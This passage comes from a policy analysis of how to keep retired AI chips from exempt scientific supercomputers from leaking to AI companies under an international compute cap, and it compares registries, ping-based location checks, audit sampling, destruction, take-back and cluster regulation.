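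A registry that began with new chips would omit Frontier, Aurora and other machines that laboratories bought before the cap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. Owners could then send some of those chips back to be retrofitted with secure hardware that enforces agreed rules. A retrofit seems hard to justify for a machine near retirement, but the census would be easy for the largest supercomputers because their approximate chip counts are already public.

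### Checking a chip's location

Officials could also check where chips are without visiting them. In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away (300,000 kilometres per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). Checks from several servers narrow down the chip's location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

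*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), a more recent assessment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less optimistic. It expects a "feasible but non-trivial" cost and warns that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET still rates ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the best way to verify location. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. That would suit retired chips well, because a university given them would not have to set up its own checking system.

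Location checks would be less useful against leakage than against smuggling. They can show that a chip has left the country, but a laboratory might sell its chips to a company a few kilometres away. Even a reply within one millisecond shows only that a chip is within 150 kilometres of the server checking it, which is not enough to tell a research centre in Edinburgh from a company in Glasgow. The H100 has secure hardware that could sign its replies, but the V100 has nothing comparable. For most machines that will retire in the next few years, officials would probably have to rely on records and inspections.

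The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which allows periodic audits or inventories as an alternative to location pings. This version covers chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it would not apply if an American laboratory sold its chips to an American AI company.

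The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

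### How many chips an auditor has to check

Auditors can test a large registry by checking a small random sample of it. If 5 percent of the chips that a laboratory has on record are missing, 59 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 59 chips are in place is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent. If only 1 percent are missing, the same confidence requires 299 checks, because 0.99^299 is about 5 percent.

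The number of checks needed is ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f), where p is the confidence required and f is the fraction of chips missing. CNAS used this formula to calculate that 229 checks would reveal with 90 percent confidence whether smugglers had taken 10,000 chips out of a million.

The formula assumes that the auditor picks chips at random from the whole list, gives the laboratory little notice, and can reliably read each identifier. It also assumes that the list is very long, so a small machine needs somewhat fewer checks than the formula gives. For Derecho's 328 A100s, 55 checks would be enough to detect 16 missing chips, and 207 would be enough to detect three. Most importantly, the formula assumes that every chip is on the list, and sampling from the registry cannot reveal a chip that nobody registered.

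If 1 percent of the chips were missing, 59 checks would detect the loss only 45 percent of the time, so a clean result is not strong evidence that every chip is still there. Seven yearly audits of 59 checks each would detect the loss 98 percent of the time if the chips had gone missing before the first audit. But most exempt chips would leave when the machine shuts down, and workers already have to handle every node then. It would make sense to sample while the machine is running and count every chip when it is dismantled.

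Auditors would also often find discrepancies with innocent causes. If 5 percent of chips fail each year and staff take a month to record each replacement, about 0.4 percent of the entries will be wrong at any time. An audit of 299 chips at an honest laboratory would then have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one discrepancy. If one chip is missing, auditors should therefore ask about repairs rather than impose a penalty.

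Audits on this scale would be cheap. CNAS estimated about $200 per inspection, with the owner posting the chip to a government office, where staff would examine and return it. Fixed costs, mostly salaries, made up almost all of the $11 million. The number of checks depends on the smallest loss that must be detected. In the example of a cap of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents a year, research centres would eventually hold about 210,000 exempt H100-equivalents. If each chip were one H100-equivalent, detecting a 1 percent loss would take 299 checks and cost $60,000. Detecting the loss of 107 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in a year, would take about 5,800 checks and cost $1.2 million.

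Mailing chips would be awkward for supercomputers with water-cooled modules, and CSET considers it less robust than ping-based checks. An inspector could instead read the identifiers on site, which would probably cost more per visit but less per chip.

### Destroying chips or returning them to the manufacturer

The simplest alternative is to destroy every accelerator when an exempt machine retires, with inspectors watching. A shredder working at the speed of Oak Ridge's drive shredder would take about 110 hours, or 14 working days, to destroy all 39,424 of Frontier's accelerators. Detaching them would add about $790,000, at the illustrative $20 each. Inspectors would still need an accurate count of the chips the machine had contained, but would not have to track any of them afterwards.

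The larger loss from destruction falls on the people who could have used the chips. The owner loses the resale price, and universities lose a source of free computing. The 1,080 Yellowstone nodes that went to Stanford would not have been a threat to anyone. Destruction also creates electronic waste sooner, and a chip that could have run for another five years has to be replaced if a laboratory still has work for it. Letting laboratories sell everything except the processor package would reduce the waste.

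They could also offer the chips to other exempt research centres first and shred only those that no centre wanted. This would preserve most scientific reuse, though officials would have to track the chips that were transferred.

Manufacturers could also lease accelerators to laboratories, or sell them with a duty to take them back. Leased chips would never become government property, so the American rules that favour selling usable equipment probably would not apply to them. Somebody would also have to account for the chips when the lease ended, as should have happened when Carnegie Mellon's loan from Los Alamos ended.

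Vendor take-back does not prevent leakage by itself. Manufacturers often already hold the disposal rights, and they can resell the chips to an AI company. The agreement would have to require manufacturers to report every chip they take back and what they do with it, or limit resale to other exempt users. Take-back would then be a form of tracking in which a few large companies such as HPE, rather than dozens of universities, keep the records. The drawback is that these companies make money from resale. Officials would also need a rule for what happens to the leases when a manufacturer fails or changes owner, as Cray did.

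### Charging chips to the cap

Governments could instead let retired chips go anywhere but count them against the cap when they leave exempt use. If the cap is 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and research centres sell 15,000 to AI companies in one year, manufacturers may sell only 985,000 new ones outside science, so total supply to other users stays the same. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not discuss exempt chips, but their proposal would already let governments adjust production quotas in response to hardware stockpiles.

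Retired chips could count against the buyer's allowance. An AI company with an allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents could use it for new chips or retired ones. Summit's V100s would then be almost impossible to sell, since even free ones cost more per unit of computing than new GB200s. This assumes that scarcity raises the price of allowances and not the price of GB200s. Livermore might still find buyers for El Capitan's more efficient chips if it were willing to sell them.

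Negotiators would have to agree on how much an old chip counts against a quota. Its peak rate is easy to look up but probably overstates its usefulness, so a laboratory might argue that the chip should count for less. The bigger problem is that officials have to know when a chip leaves. If the seller doesn't report it, the chip isn't counted, so this system depends heavily on honest reports.

Counting the chips against the cap at purchase would avoid that problem. In the same example, research centres would receive their 30,000 H100-equivalents from inside the cap, and everyone else would share the remaining 970,000. The exemption would become a reserved share, so scientists would still be sure of their supply, and total production would stay within the cap even if the chips were later resold. AI companies would get 3 percent fewer new chips, which is somewhat unfair to them if many of the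 exempt chips wear out in laboratories or are destroyed. As a compromise, the agreement could count half of each purchase. If every exempt chip were later resold in working order, the uncounted half would add only 1.5 percent of the cap to the supply.

Neither version works under a halt, because manufacturers make no chips for other users, leaving nothing to subtract the exempt chips from. A charge keeps the world's total supply within the limit, but inspectors can't use it to find out who has the chips. One buyer could still gather a large number of retired accelerators in a single building.

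### Regulating every large cluster

Governments could also regulate any large group of chips, wherever they came from, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. Belfield's version begins with reports on large data centres and could later add audits and usage reports. A retired supercomputer would come under these rules as soon as a new owner rebuilt it. The rules would also cover machines that laboratories bought before the cap.

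This is the most expensive of the alternatives if governments set it up only to control retired chips, because inspectors would also have to cover all the AI companies. But an agreement that limits training needs such inspections anyway, so including retired chips would add little cost. Inspections would intrude more on companies and laboratories with large sites, and hardly at all on the owner of a few old cards.

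| Remedy | Cost | Lost scientific reuse | Electronic waste | Privacy | Dependence on honest records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle tracking | Up to about $11 million a year, by CNAS's estimate for a larger programme | None, unless paperwork deters recipients | No increase | Officials know who holds each chip for its whole life | High, but random audits reduce it |
| Witnessed destruction | Cheap to carry out, but the owner loses the resale value | Nearly all, unless other laboratories get first choice | Most, because chips become waste years early | Little intrusion, except at secret sites | Moderate, since inspectors need the original chip count |
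| Leasing or take-back with reporting | Mostly hidden in the price of the machine | Depends on where the manufacturer sends the chips | Little, if the manufacturer reuses them | Manufacturers hold most of the information | High, but on a few companies |
| Charge on leaving exempt use | Low for governments; AI companies get fewer new chips | None | No increase | Officials see only transfers out of science | Very high, because silence avoids the charge |
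| Regulation of every large cluster | Highest, unless the agreement already requires it | None | No increase | Intrusive for large sites, light for small ones | Lower at known sites, which inspectors can visit |

Spies would also want a registry of every exempt chip, since it would show which laboratories had the most computing power and where it was located. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A similar body could hold the registry and give each government only totals and audit results, although a weapons laboratory might still refuse to list its machines.

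### Whether tracking is worth the trouble

The best reason not to track exempt chips is that there are so few of them. If leakage adds only 1.5 percent a year to the cap, governments could lower the cap by that much. Supporters of tracking can reply that a small stock is also cheap to monitor. That reply is persuasive under a halt but weak under a cap that lets AI companies buy a million new chips a year, because 15,000 extra chips would give a company little that it could not buy legally.

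Tracking only the exempt chips, the 3 percent that went to science, would protect the accounting behind the cap. It would do little to reveal a hidden training site, because officials would not know where the other 97 percent were.

Leakage may also stop without intervention because old chips become uneconomic, but only while buyers can get newer ones. A tight cap or a halt could cut off that supply.

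Universities would have to do much of the tracking. Stanford spread its nodes from Yellowstone across several clusters, including small ones for classes, and under full tracking somebody would have to report each move for years. Shavit thinks data-centre operators are well suited to this kind of record-keeping, but a professor with a rack of donated servers is less so. Belfield's rule that the last holder is responsible for missing chips could make universities refuse donations altogether, which would prevent reuse just as shredding does.

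The burden would be smaller where records already exist, as they do for equipment that universities buy with US federal grants. An agreement could build on those records and let any holder end its responsibility by handing its chips to a free collection service.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips as well as monitoring large clusters, and they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. They point out that secret data centres may be hard to find, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor. Distributed training is also a problem for cluster monitoring, because it could let retired chips contribute to a big training run without joining a large cluster.

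Their argument supports a system that tracks all AI chips, including exempt ones, not a separate registry for science alone. It also assumes that the records are mostly right, which US export controls give reason to doubt. CNAS's *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range shows how little officials know about chips after the first sale. Inspections of large clusters would still be a useful check on the registry.

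### Exempting small lots and old chips

Exempting small quantities of chips could remove most of the burden. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips as long as these remained a small part of the market, and Shavit would exempt individual buyers on a similar condition. Eight V100s equal only one H100-equivalent, so a limit in H100-equivalents would make more sense than a limit on the number of chips.

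An exemption for each buyer would also need a national ceiling. For example, if a country could have at most 1,000 H100-equivalents outside the registry at any time, a laboratory could give small lots of chips to schools and universities without registering them until the country reached the ceiling. Shipping 256 racks of Summit's V100s to 256 buyers would exceed that ceiling after about 73 racks. Officials would have to record the size of each gift, but they would not need to track individual chips afterwards.

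*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues instead that governments should set the threshold low, because a registry costs little to run. They could extend oversight later if smaller or older chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected, which would be much harder if nobody knew where those chips were. The two approaches are compatible if small holders only have to register their chips once and report when they pass them on, while audits and location checks apply to large holders.

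Performance is a better test than age for deciding when old chips can leave the registry. Titan's K20Xs were each only about 0.004 H100-equivalents, so a limit of 0.05 per chip would have released them at shutdown but kept Summit's V100s, at 0.13, under control.

If the agreement sets a cap that allows better chips every year, officials can raise that limit over time and eventually release V100s, which will by then matter as little as K20Xs do now. If the agreement imposes a halt, the limit should stay where it is, or fall if better training methods make old chips more useful.
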